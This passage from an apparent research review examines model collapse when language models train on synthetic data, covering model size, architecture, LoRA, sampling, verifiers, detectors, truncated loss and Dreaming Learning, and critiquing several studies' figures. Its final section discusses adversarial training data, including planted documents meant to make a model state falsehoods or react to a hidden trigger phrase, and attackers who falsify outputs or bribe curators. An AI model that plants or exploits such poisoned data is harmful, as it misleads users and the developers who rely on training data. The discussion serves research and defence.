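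Larger models degraded less in the TinyStories experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. When each generation's training data replaced the previous generation's, test loss rose between generations 1 and 4 by 0.66 for the smallest Llama-2 model and by 0.52 for the largest.

The interpolation threshold does not explain the disagreement, at least if one simply compares parameters with training tokens. The theory predicts that larger models suffer less above the threshold and more below it. The OPT and GPT-2 models were far above it, with over 100 million parameters and at most 2.1 million tokens, yet the larger ones suffered more. The TinyStories models had between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter, which puts them below the threshold, but there the larger models suffered less. This comparison is a crude way to apply a theory about regression with random features, and the theory covers only one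 round of training. Still, the theory does not reliably predict how a particular language model will behave.

A third study, *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers much larger models. The researchers fine-tuned four Pythia models, which share their pretraining data and procedure and differ only in size. They first trained each model on human examples of a task and had it write new examples, without using a verifier to check them. They then trained it further on mixtures with 0% to 50% synthetic data, for one round in most conditions and up to three in a few. The table shows the share of grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test that each model solved after one round.

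| Pythia model | No synthetic data | 30% synthetic | Loss in points | Loss relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 8.2% | 5.1% | 3.1 | 38% |
| 1.4B | 15.7% | 11.8% | 3.9 | 25% |
| 6.9B | 24.1% | 19.3% | 4.8 | 20% |
| 12B | 28.6% | 24.1% | 4.5 | 16% |

Du and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. Larger models had smaller relative losses, but the smallest model lost the fewest points. Because the test has 1,319 problems, chance alone produces an uncertainty of roughly one to two points in each loss if the runs are independent. The losses in points differ by no more than that. The main runs with the 6.9B model used three random seeds. The other sizes appeared only in a smaller set of runs on selected tasks, which Du and colleagues acknowledge have less statistical power.

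The paper also contradicts itself. The 6.9B model's accuracy after one round with 30% synthetic data is 19.3% in the comparison of sizes but 23.8% in the table on repeated rounds. With the second figure its relative loss would be about 1%, and it would appear far more robust than the 12B model. For the share of synthetic data at which a model loses less than 10% of its accuracy, Du and colleagues give the formula

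12% + 3.5% × log₁₀(N/10⁹),

where N is the number of parameters. For the 410M and 12B models this yields about 11% and 16%, but they report values of 15% and 27% for the same models. They also describe the work of Shumailov and colleagues as a study of image generation, although its best-known experiment used OPT-125M. The figures therefore deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

In most comparisons of model size, each model trained on examples it had written itself, which is a problem even if the figures are correct. If the 410M model solved 8% of the test problems, most of its synthetic solutions were probably wrong, and the 12B model's were probably better. The larger model may have lost less because its data was better, rather than because it tolerates bad data better. The OPT, GPT-2 and TinyStories comparisons have the same weakness.

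### Recursive stability

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, developed a theory that can in principle cover any architecture. It starts from two sequences of recursive training whose original human datasets, S₀ and S₀′, differ in a single example. The model is recursively stable with parameter γ if, after i generations,

d(G⁽ⁱ⁾(S₀), G⁽ⁱ⁾(S₀′)) ≤ γ

for every such pair, where G⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of generation i and d is a chosen measure of distance. A small γ means that no single human example has much influence on what later models write. This does not make the output good, since a model that always wrote the same sentence would be perfectly stable.

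The theory therefore also uses d_TV(n), the distance between a distribution and what a model of the given type learns from n examples of it. Fu and colleagues assume that each generation trains on a mixture with a constant share α of original human data, and that the rest is the previous model's output. They bound the difference between a learner's error on real data and its error on the mixed dataset. The drift over the generations contributes a term proportional to

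d_TV(n) · (1 − (1 − α)^i)/α.

As the share of human data, α, approaches zero, the fraction approaches the number of generations, i, so the errors add up from one generation to the next. With 10% human data, the fraction is 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. With 50%, it never exceeds 2.

Architecture affects the bound through γ and d_TV(n), which in principle allows a comparison between network types, but the available estimates do not distinguish between them. Fu and colleagues quote a rate of n^(−1/4) for d_TV(n) for both diffusion models and generative adversarial networks, two common kinds of image generator, and the drift term in their result for transformers shrinks at the same rate.

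The result for transformers concerns in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. The transformer reads n labelled examples and predicts labels for new inputs. These predictions then join the human examples in the prompt for the next generation. The proof draws on *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023), which analysed how much one example in a prompt can influence the predictions that follow. In experiments with the GPT-2 architecture, this influence declined as the prompt grew. For a transformer with L layers, Fu and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor,

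γ ≤ (1 − α)^i · B^((i+1)L)/(2n + 1), with B = (1 + 2b)e^(2b),

where b is an upper limit on the size of the attention weights. Each generation can multiply a disturbance by B^L, while the human data multiplies it by 1 − α. For the two to cancel over many generations, the human share has to be at least

1 − B^(−L).

Fu and colleagues emphasise that a constant share of human data is enough. This share does not depend on the number of generations, but it can be very close to 100%. If b = 0.1, one layer requires about 32% human data, six layers require 90% and twelve require 99%. If b = 1, even six layers allow less than one synthetic example in 100 million. Fu and colleagues say that depth is typically small in practice and give six-layer models as an example, but the GPT-2 models in *Strong Model Collapse* had 12 to 24 layers.

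These shares guarantee stability, but a real transformer may need far less human data because the proof assumes the worst case at every layer. The theorem for accumulation shows how loose the bounds can be, since one term contains the factor i!, the product of all whole numbers up to i, which exceeds 3.6 million at generation ten. Yet test loss did not rise when Gerstgrasser and colleagues retrained transformers under accumulation. The theory identifies two ways architecture could matter, but it does not show that deeper transformers collapse sooner, or that transformers resist collapse better than other networks when developers retrain their weights.

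### Starting weights and LoRA

Pretrained weights contain information from a lot of human text, and recursive fine-tuning under replacement does not erase all of it at once. A model that starts from random weights in every generation can learn only from its current training set. This is a reason to expect pretrained models to deteriorate less, but they can also revert to behavior learned in pretraining.

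A follow-up test in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* used the released OPT-125M model, which had not trained on WikiText-2, to score text that the fine-tuned models had written. Text from the earliest rounds was the most predictable to it, which suggests that this text still resembled what OPT-125M had learned in pretraining. According to the researchers, training on such text moves a fine-tuned model back towards its pretraining distribution and away from Wikipedia. Some of the rise in perplexity in the OPT experiments may therefore reflect a return to general web text rather than a loss of variety.

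If pretrained weights limit the damage, it should level off near the performance of the released model. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, OPT-125M's perplexity stayed well below its value before fine-tuning. In the TinyStories experiment, where every generation started from random weights, the small GPT-2 model was still getting worse between generations 4 and 10. These results are consistent with pretrained weights limiting the damage, but the two experiments also differ in text, sampling method and length of training.

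LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with k rows and k columns, it uses

W′ = W + UV,

where U has k rows and r columns, V has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. With k = 4,096 and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. As with a small m in the regression model, this limits how much of the synthetic error the model can absorb. It can also limit what the model learns from the human part of the data.

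The effect over many generations depends on how developers use the correction. If they train a new correction on the original weights in every generation, the total change never exceeds rank r. If they merge each correction into the weights before training the next, the ranks can add up, so with r = 8 the change can reach rank 80 after ten generations, a much weaker restriction. The size comparisons above do not test either procedure. A fair test would also have to account for learning rates, because the best rate is usually higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. A model that has learned less from its data will also have absorbed fewer of its errors.

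### Network type and tokenizer

All the language-model experiments described so far used transformers, so their results cannot show whether other networks would resist collapse better. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, explains one difference that could matter. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and updates a hidden state,

h_t = φ(W_e · e_t + W_h · h_(t−1)),

where e_t represents the current token, the W's are weight matrices and φ is a fixed function. Everything that the network retains from earlier text has to fit into h_t, which has a constant size. A transformer can look up any earlier position in its context directly. A recurrent network might therefore lose connections between distant parts of a text, and its successor would train on text in which such connections are rarer. Ott's own proofs about collapse concern linear regression and bell curves,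 so they do not test this.

Similar conjectures are possible for newer designs. State-space models also compress earlier text into a state of constant size. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so each part trains on fewer examples, which could make rare material easier to lose. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it token by token, which could change the kinds of error they pass on. These arguments are not enough to predict how large the effect would be.

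Existing results that suggest an effect of network type may have other explanations. The image generators that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained lost details under accumulation while their language models did not, but the image generators were trained on photographs and the language models on stories. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, OPT-125M had lower perplexity when it shared its output with GPT-2 than with a second copy of itself. Both are transformers, so this is more likely to reflect differences in pretraining than in network type.

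The tokenizer affects which units of text can disappear from synthetic training data. If a rare word has its own token, a dataset that omits the word has no examples of that token for the next model to learn from. If the tokenizer builds the word from common pieces, those pieces still appear in other words, but the model can lose the ability to combine them into the rare one. Smaller pieces might help with regular words, whose parts recur elsewhere, but do little for unusual names.

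Researchers can compare loss between models with different tokenizers by dividing the total loss on a passage by its number of bytes. They also need to measure the amount of synthetic text in bytes, because 64 tokens may cover more text with one tokenizer than with another. If they match token counts instead, one model may have to generate a longer continuation from the same prompt.

### An experiment that would isolate architecture

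A controlled comparison has to separate how well a model writes training text from how well it copes with training text of poor quality. Let D(s, t) be the increase in loss on human text when target model t trains on text from source model s, compared with training on human text for equally long. It has four parts:

D(s, t) = μ + a_s + b_t + c_st.

Here μ is the average increase, a_s is the extra harm done by text from s, b_t is the extra sensitivity of t, and c_st is any effect specific to the pair. In ordinary recursive training, each model trains on text from the same kind of model, so researchers observe only D(s, s) and cannot separate a_s from b_t. They can separate them by training every target on text from every source.

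To compare a transformer with a state-space model, for example, the experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Train both from random weights on the same human text, with the same tokenizer, at three or more sizes. Choose pairs with equal loss on unseen human text, because two networks with equal numbers of parameters may not be equally good.
2. Have each model write a synthetic dataset of the same length in bytes, at a temperature of 1 and with a separate random seed for each text.
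3. Train new copies of both networks on both datasets, with synthetic shares of 0%, 10%, 50% and 100%. The 0% runs are the control and receive the same number of training steps.
4. Continue for ten generations under replacement and under accumulation, once with each network learning from its own output and once with both learning from the same source.
5. Measure loss per byte on common and rare text separately, along with the variety of the output and accuracy on tasks.

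Researchers could use the same design to test the other factors, changing only one at a time. To test LoRA, they would use the same pretrained model throughout and tune each fine-tuning method until both learned equally well from human text. To test starting weights, they would compare a pretrained network with a randomly initialized version of the same network, and count the pretraining corpus as human data that the pretrained version has already received.

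The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. In Srivastava's five runs of Pythia-160m, the final perplexity had a standard deviation of about 5%. If other networks vary as much, five or six runs per condition would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. Detecting a 5% difference with the same probability would take about 17 runs per condition. Such an experiment is feasible with small models, but the result would need to be tested separately on much larger ones, because the effect of size has changed direction between experiments.

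## Which training methods make a model more resistant?

Training methods are easier to study than architecture because researchers can change one step of recursive training without changing the model. They have varied how the source model generates text, which of that text the target model is trained on, and how the target model learns from it. Several of these changes slow the decline in small models. In the experiments where the decline stopped altogether, the training loop still included human text or some other outside information.

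### How the source model writes

The easiest change is to how the source model samples words. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared six sampling methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) on WikiText-2. In each of nine further generations, they trained a fresh copy of the released model on passages of 256 human tokens and 256 tokens generated by the previous model, computing the loss only on the synthetic half. New passages replaced the old ones. The table shows perplexity on human text.

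| Sampling method | GPT-2, generation 9 | SmolLM2, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| Five-way beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Temperature 1, no restriction | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Only the 50 likeliest tokens | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Only the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% | 49.0 | 21.8 |
| Starting value, all methods | about 29 | about 13 |

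Beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used for OPT-125M, did nearly the worst damage to both SmolLM2 and GPT-2. With unrestricted sampling, SmolLM2's perplexity rose by only 10% over nine generations of replacement. But for GPT-2, unrestricted sampling was the most harmful of the four random methods, and after nine generations the model's text had almost no statistical resemblance to human writing. This is probably because more of GPT-2's improbable continuations were nonsense, so excluding them did more good than harm. The best sampling method therefore depends on the model, and developers have to find it by testing.

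### Selection by a verifier

A verifier can add information that the source model lacks. A compiler rejects invalid programs using the language rules its developers built into it, and a historian can spot a wrong date in an article she could not have written. Checking is often easier than writing, so even an unreliable check can help.

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers is correct, and that the verifier accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Among the accepted answers, the odds of a correct one are

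p′/(1 − p′) = (a/b) · p/(1 − p).

A verifier that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones is only slightly better than a coin toss, but it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1.2 each round. If 20% of the answers are correct at first and every model reproduces its training data perfectly, the share of correct answers rises to 23% after one round and 61% after ten. Real training adds errors, but in this example the share still rises as long as they reduce the odds by less than a sixth per round.

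The main drawback is that verifiers discard text. The weak verifier accepts about half of the answers. A strict one with a = 6% and b = 1% brings the share of correct answers to 60% in a single round, but it accepts only one answer in 50. Unless the developer generates more text to compensate, the next training set shrinks and rare material disappears faster.

The verifier's own errors limit what repeated selection can achieve. The formula that Song and colleagues use for accepted programs also shows what happens in the long run. If the verifier never changes and each model reproduces the accepted text exactly, the distribution after t rounds is proportional to

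p(c | x) · r(x, c)^t,

where r is the probability of acceptance. The outputs with the highest acceptance rate gradually displace all others, whether or not they are right. Suppose that half of the answers are correct and the verifier accepts 80% of these. Another 40% contain errors that it always catches, and the last 10% contain an error it likes, so that it accepts 90% of them. Accuracy jumps to 82% after one round, falls to 61% after ten, and is below its initial 50% from the fourteenth round on. An experiment with five generations would record a clear success. Preventing the later decline requires new information, for example regular human checks of what the verifier accepts. (An attacker could exploit the same weakness on purpose.)

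Feng and colleagues (2024) tested selection on purely synthetic data in *Beyond Model Collapse*. According to Drayson and colleagues, the selected data gave results close to those of the original human data. Adapala (2025) cites the same work in *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* as evidence that imperfect verifiers can prevent collapse. Adapala also makes the stronger claim that selective feedback improves language models under recursive training.

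His experiment used the instruction-following version of Gemma 2B. In each of five generations, the model wrote 100 summaries of scientific articles and then trained on those that passed a filter, updating the same LoRA adapter each time. The filter kept summaries with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.15. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, so the filter needs a reference summary, presumably the human-written abstract. One control trained on all 100 summaries. Another discarded as many summaries as the filter did, but at random, to separate the effect of selection from that of having less data.

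| ROUGE-L on 50 test articles | Start | Generation 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 0.1746 | 0.1684 | −3.6% |
| Random selection | 0.1746 | 0.1672 | −4.2% |
| Quality filter | 0.1746 | 0.1746 | none |

Adapala reports that the filtered model improved by 6.6%, but he measures this from 0.1638, its score after an initial drop, while he measures the controls from the common starting score. From that starting score, the filtered model stayed level. Two other measures of summary quality improved slightly, by 0.35% and 2.3%. Two human raters preferred the filtered model's summaries to the unfiltered control's, but they did not compare either with the original model's.

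Two other details weaken the evidence. The filter let some bad summaries through to imitate careless feedback. The paper calls the probability of this small and defines it as one minus the average ROUGE-L score. That average was around 0.17, so the formula as printed would let through about 83% of the summaries that should have failed. The reported confidence intervals are also implausibly narrow for 50 articles, since they imply that nearly all summaries had the same score. At most, the experiment shows that selecting summaries by comparing them with human references prevented a small decline on one task in one model. If the resilience came from those references, it is hardly an emergent property of the model.

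*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives error bounds for a model that filters its text by its own confidence, without outside references to check against. In their analysis, errors grow exponentially without this filtering unless there is enough real data. Filtering by confidence can help if the model recognises good text more reliably than it produces it. In the code experiments by Song and colleagues, however, that ability did not protect the models, which became more confident in their own programs as the programs got worse.

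### Estimating who wrote the text

When developers know which documents are human, they can give them more weight. Web text rarely comes with this information, so Drayson and colleagues estimate it:

1. Train a detector on labelled examples of human and machine text. They used ModernBERT, a small language model for classifying text, and examples from 27 different source models.
2. Have the detector estimate the probability q_i that a machine wrote document i.
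3. Give each document the weight w_i = (1 − q_i)^b / Σ (1 − q_j)^b, where b is at least 1. A higher b penalises suspicious documents more.
4. Draw a new training set according to these weights. It is 50% larger than the old one and contains no document more than ten times.

With b = 2, for example, a document with q = 0.5 is 25 times as likely to enter the training set as one with q = 0.9. Suspicious documents can still be selected, so a detector error does not automatically exclude a human text.

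The experiment ran for nine generations, with human text in the training pool each time. When half of the pool was human and the synthetic text came from unrestricted sampling, resampling gave GPT-2 a 26% lower perplexity than training on the whole pool. The reduction was 4% when the synthetic text was sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens. For SmolLM2, resampling lowered perplexity by 1.5% to 2.5%. When a third of the pool was human, it lowered perplexity by 2% to 7% across the two models. However, in two of the SmolLM2 runs at temperature 0.9, the model's text scored 10% to 13% lower with resampling on a standard measure of similarity to human text.

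Resampling also beat a hypothetical perfect detector that removes all synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text is useful, but the difference may also come from the amount of training. When half the pool is human text, the resampled set is three times as large as the human half, so one pass through it gives the model three times as many training examples. The resampled set is also 1.5 times as large as the full pool, which may account for some of the gain over ordinary training.

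Resampling helps less when the data contains little human text. If human documents receive ten times the average weight of synthetic ones, resampling raises a human share of 50% to 91% and a share of 10% to 53%, but a share of 1% only to 9%. The detector also has to work on text from new models. Its accuracy was 95% on familiar kinds of text and 86% on new subjects and text from GPT-4, a model absent from its training data. If it mainly misclassifies unusual human writing, resampling could reduce the share of rare text it is meant to preserve.

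*SynthSentry* applies detection to a whole corpus before training, without access to the source model or labelled synthetic text. It computes three statistics: the variety of words, how steeply phrase frequencies fall from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's perplexity. Low disagreement counts as a sign of machine writing. The three numbers form a vector f, and the score is its distance from the average μ of a clean reference sample,

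s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where Σ describes how the three statistics vary together in clean text. A developer can then remove the highest-scoring parts of the corpus until the rest scores below a threshold.

The tool's false alarm rate depended on how its threshold was set. With a simple method based on 15 clean documents, the tool wrongly flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical texts, against a target of 5%. With a separate set of 100 clean documents, false alarms fell to between 4% and 7%. Most of these texts were made from templates, so the tool may perform differently on real contracts or medical notes.

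The filter's benefit for training remains unproven. In the main test, the contamination was repetitive sentences that the researchers wrote by hand. Word variety alone tracked the amount of contamination better than the combined score did (rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.93). None of the tests used text from recursive training. In a small fine-tuning experiment, a model learned eight invented facts almost perfectly from a corpus that was 70% contaminated, which left the filter almost nothing to improve. When the filter removed 75% of the corpus, it deleted some of the facts, and recall fell to 75% in one run and 63% in another. Scoring a billion tokens would take five to ten months on one processor core, though graphics processors would be faster.

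### Keeping the text that surprises the model

Gambetta and colleagues select training documents by perplexity, so they don't need to know whether a person or a model wrote them. The model computes the perplexity of every candidate document, and they fine-tune it on the documents with the highest values. The idea is that predictable documents mostly repeat what the model has already learned, and that training on them makes its predictions even more confident. They report that training on the filtered data matched or beat training on human data across several datasets and model families, and that it made next-token predictions much less concentrated. The filter requires one pass of the model over each document and no training.

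However, rare facts are not the only cause of high perplexity, which can also come from a garbled page or a wrong date. When Drayson and colleagues restricted GPT-2's sampling to the 50 most likely tokens, its text became more predictable over successive generations, and a filter that favors high-perplexity text would have counteracted this. With unrestricted sampling, the text became less predictable and turned into incoherent passages, which the same filter would have favored.

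Filters that keep confident text and filters that keep surprising text can both work, even though the first kind removes much of what the second would keep. Keeping confident text is useful when the main problem is invented nonsense, while keeping surprising text is useful when the main problem is narrowing. A developer would first have to find out which problem is occurring, for instance by using a fixed reference model to score successive generations of text. Adding an upper limit on perplexity to a surprise filter might exclude the worst nonsense, at the risk of losing some rare human text.

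### Ignoring tokens that the model already knows

Truncated cross-entropy applies a similar idea to single tokens. Ordinary training minimises the prediction error −ln p for every token. The truncated version uses

L(p) = −ln p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ,

with a threshold γ that is usually 0.9. The model still reads the confident tokens as context, but they no longer change its parameters. Focal loss, an older method from image recognition, reduces their influence gradually, by multiplying −ln p by (1 − p)².

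Take the phrase "the tower of flint", in which a model has just read "the" and gives the next three tokens the following probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | Truncated loss | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tower | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| flint | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.70 |

Truncation reduces the total loss by only 1.4%, so each token the model predicts confidently has little effect on its own. But these tokens are very common, especially in synthetic text, and they all push the model towards greater certainty. Truncation removes this push once the model gives a token more than 90% probability.

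Truncated training has a drawback in principle. Suppose that "of" follows in 99% of cases. When the model's estimate for "of" is above 90%, truncated training skips those cases and uses only the remaining 1%, which pulls the estimate back down. If this prediction were trained to convergence, the estimate would end near 90%, and the model would depart from the usual word ten times as often as people do. Short fine-tuning probably stops well before that point, but long pretraining might not.

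The researchers who proposed truncation tested it on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B over five generations. They measured resistance by testing the models on facts from the first part of the dataset, which the models regenerated at every stage. A model answers a question correctly if it gives a true sentence a higher probability than a false one. Guessing yields 50%, and the researchers defined failure as accuracy below 75%. Their main claim, that truncation lets a model tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data, refers to how long a model trained before its accuracy fell below that threshold.

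The published accuracies do not support a single factor. The crossing points in the table are estimates based on straight lines drawn between the scores of successive generations. The mixed dataset combines Wikipedia text with common-sense and maths problems.

| Model and data | Generations to failure, ordinary loss | Generations to failure, truncated loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wikipedia | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
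| Llama, mixed | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Gemma, Wikipedia | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, mixed | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The figure of 2.3 is for Llama on Wikipedia text, but these scores give only 1.7 there, which the researchers also use in their conclusion. Focal loss lasted 2.9 generations there too, although they describe it as less robust. The threshold strongly affects the results. For example, Gemma's long survival on Wikipedia text depends on two scores of 75.2% and 75.5%.

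Some of truncation's advantage was present before any synthetic data entered training. After training on clean Wikipedia text, Llama scored 61.8% with truncation and 58.5% without it on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings. Five generations later the scores were 48.4% and 45.7%, so the model trained with truncation had lost slightly more. But it forgot less about the first part of the dataset, losing 13 points instead of 16. On mixed data it also kept its grammar score, which fell by four points under ordinary training. Truncation seems to have improved fine-tuning in general and resistance for some abilities.

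A study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that drew press attention in September 2026 is almost certainly the published version of this work. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes the same family of "confidence-aware" losses, truncated cross-entropy, an open test suite and the same factor of 2.3. She writes that models tolerated a 2.3 times higher proportion of synthetic information. However, the experiment behind that figure measured time to failure, so it does not show that the synthetic share of a training set could safely be 2.3 times as large.

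### Practising on improbable text

Low sampling temperature pushes a model towards common words, and Dreaming Learning tries to push it back. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, add a second task to every training step. The model first learns from the ordinary training data. It also writes a batch of text at a temperature T_d above 1, which makes rare tokens more frequent, and learns from that batch as well. The combined loss is

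L = L_regular + α · L_dream,

where α sets the weight of the high-temperature text.

The effect of dreaming depends on its settings. Suppose the next word has two options, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. In text sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the rarer word appears only 4% of the time, and a model trained on that text would learn the lower figure. With T_d = 1.5 and α = 0.8, the two tasks balance when the model gives the rarer word a probability of about 11%. Milder settings can make the correction too weak. If the source model samples at 0.8, the rarer word falls to 6% without dreaming and to about 7% with T_d = 1.1 and α = 0.5.

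The cleanest experiment used a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Benati and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 steps of a ten-state chain, had it add 5,000 steps in each generation at a temperature of 0.7, and retrained it on all the accumulated data. Over 5,000 generations, ordinary training made the chain more and more deterministic. They measured this with the eigenvalues of the transition probability table, which show how quickly the starting state stops affecting later ones. With T_d = 1.5 and α = 0.8, the eigenvalues stayed constant, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the long-run distribution of states and the original was more than 100 times smaller than with ordinary training. However, the influence of past states faded slightly too quickly because these settings made rare transitions more likely.

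These results qualify the earlier finding that accumulation keeps error bounded. In an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent language model, test loss under accumulation rose by 0.0087 per generation at a temperature of 0.7 but by only 0.0001 at a temperature of 1. Four generations at the lower temperature would add about 0.03, which could easily go undetected in an experiment as short as the one on TinyStories. The drift fits the theory that accumulation slows a repeated bias without stopping it. Dreaming kept the LSTM's loss flat at both temperatures, but like truncation, it also gave a better model at the start.

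Dreaming did much less for GPT-2. Benati and colleagues pretrained the model from scratch, fine-tuned it on WikiText-2 and ran 15 generations at a temperature of 0.8, using the milder settings from the example. Perplexity on human text reached about 1,960 without dreaming and 980 with it. That is a large reduction, but a model with a perplexity of 980 is still useless for predicting ordinary English. Stronger settings might help, but the team could do only a limited search because each combination of T_d and α needs its own run. Dreaming also roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text at each step.

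### What each method has to know

No experiment has compared these methods under the same conditions. The studies used different models, data rules and measures, so the results in the table cannot be used to rank the methods. The methods differ more clearly in what a developer has to know about the training data.

| Method | Information needed | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verifier | A test, reference or judgement for each sample | Discarded text | Gemma 2B kept its summary score for five generations while controls lost about 4% |
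| Self-verification | Only the model's confidence | Discarded text | Theoretical guarantee, but code models still declined |
| Resampling with a detector | An estimate of who wrote each document | Training and running the detector | Perplexity 1.5% to 26% lower after nine generations |
| SynthSentry | A clean sample of similar text | Scoring with three models | No gain in training shown |
| Surprise filter | Only the model's perplexity | One scoring pass | Matched human data, according to Gambetta and colleagues |
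| Truncated cross-entropy | Nothing about the source | Almost none | Failure came between 0.9 and 3.4 times as late |
| Dreaming Learning | Nothing about the source | Extra generation and tuning | GPT-2's perplexity halved after 15 generations but still very high |

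## What changes when the training data is adversarial?

An attacker usually wants to change a model in a specific way, such as making it state a falsehood or respond in a hidden way to a chosen phrase, while the rest of its behavior seems normal. Adversarial data can therefore do serious harm without causing collapse under any of the usual definitions, and the harm may not show up in test loss. Researchers have studied four kinds of bad data, but only one of them over several generations of models.

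| Kind of data | What happens | Longest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | Errors enter the data by chance | One training run |
| Perturbed outputs | Someone alters or reuses a model's text before the next model trains on it | Theory only |
| Manipulated selection | Someone influences which outputs enter the next training set | Several generations of image generators |
| Planted samples | Someone adds documents of their own | One step, from a poisoned model to its successor |

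Random corruption is not adversarial, because nobody chooses the errors, but it shows how much damage bad data does without an attacker.

### Random corruption

Pure noise looks nothing like text, so a language model can in principle learn to distinguish them. Suppose a share p of the training sequences consists of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. An ideal model has to allow for noise when it predicts the first token of a sequence, which raises its loss there by at most −ln(1 − p), or 0.36 if p is 30%. After a few ordinary words, the sequence is almost certainly text, and the model's predictions are nearly as good as if there were no noise. The main drawback is that fewer training tokens contain information about language.

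Real models fall short of this ideal, but Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* that a short extra training stage helps. They trained models with 160 million and one billion parameters on web text in which random tokens replaced some of the sequences. Some of the models first trained for 500 steps on sequences from 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights. These sequences have no meaning, but each token depends on earlier ones. For the larger model, this stage took only 65 million tokens and lowered the final loss on clean text by 0.10 to 0.15. With 15% noise, that model needed 49% less natural text to match the final loss of a model without the extra stage.

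Training first on independent random tokens had almost no effect, and training first on an equal amount of clean web text helped the larger model only a little. Sequences that matched the recurrent networks' output only in the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples also gave almost none of the benefit, so longer-range patterns seem to matter. Models without this first stage tended to use corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens, while models with it gradually gave these links less weight. The method also worked on naturally messy web pages and helped more on the noisier ones.

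Noise could build up if successors were trained on the models' output, which the study did not do. If each generation's data replaces the last, every model reproduces the noise in its training data, and a random 10% of sequences are corrupted in each generation, the noisy share after t generations is 1 − 0.9^t, or 65% after ten. Human-written prompts would probably slow this buildup, because a model is unlikely to continue ordinary text with noise.

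### Perturbed outputs

An attacker could alter text that a model has written, for example by changing dates in pages that developers will later collect for training. No published experiment appears to have trained several generations of language models on outputs altered in this way. This is a large gap because such data combines two dangers that the literature treats separately, synthetic text and deliberate tampering.

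The nearest work is theoretical. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a game between an adversary and a generator. The adversary secretly picks a language, here a set of valid sentences, from a known collection and reveals valid sentences one at a time. After each one, the generator outputs a sentence. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its sentences are valid and new. In the replay version, the adversary may also present the generator's earlier outputs as examples, including invalid ones. Whether this makes the game harder for the generator depends on how winning is defined.

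| What the generator has to do | Effect of replay |
|---|---|
| Succeed after a fixed number of different examples, the same for every language | None |
| Succeed after a number of examples that may depend on the language | None for finite collections, but it makes some infinite ones impossible |
| Succeed eventually, if the adversary sooner or later reveals every valid sentence | None for collections that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it makes some larger ones impossible |
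| Eventually output a whole model that can write only valid sentences | It makes even some finite collections impossible |

Ignoring every example that matches an earlier output doesn't protect a generator that writes freely from the start, because the adversary can replay an endless supply of the generator's own sentences and reveal nothing about the language. Racca and colleagues solve the problem in the first case by restricting the generator's early outputs, which forces the adversary to show real examples. They compare their methods to the data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering that developers use.

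The adversary in this game can reuse text but not edit it, and the generator may have unlimited computing power. Winning is also weak evidence against collapse, since a generator can win with a very narrow range of sentences as long as they are valid and new.

A simple calculation suggests how much damage an attacker who does edit text could do under each data rule. Suppose that all human sources state a fact correctly, that each model repeats the mix of correct and false statements in its training data, and that the attacker falsifies 10% of the correct statements in every synthetic batch. Under replacement, 35% of the statements are correct after ten rounds. If 10% of each training set is fresh human text, 58% are correct after ten rounds, and the share eventually levels off at 53%. Under accumulation, 81% of the statements in the pool are still correct after ten rounds, but the share keeps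 falling slowly because the attacker distorts every batch in the same direction.

### Manipulated selection

Attackers who cannot edit a model's outputs may still influence which ones become training data. Some services show users several versions of an image and train later models on the ones they choose. The users then act as a verifier, and a competitor could pay some of them to choose badly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyses what happens when this manipulation continues over many generations of models.

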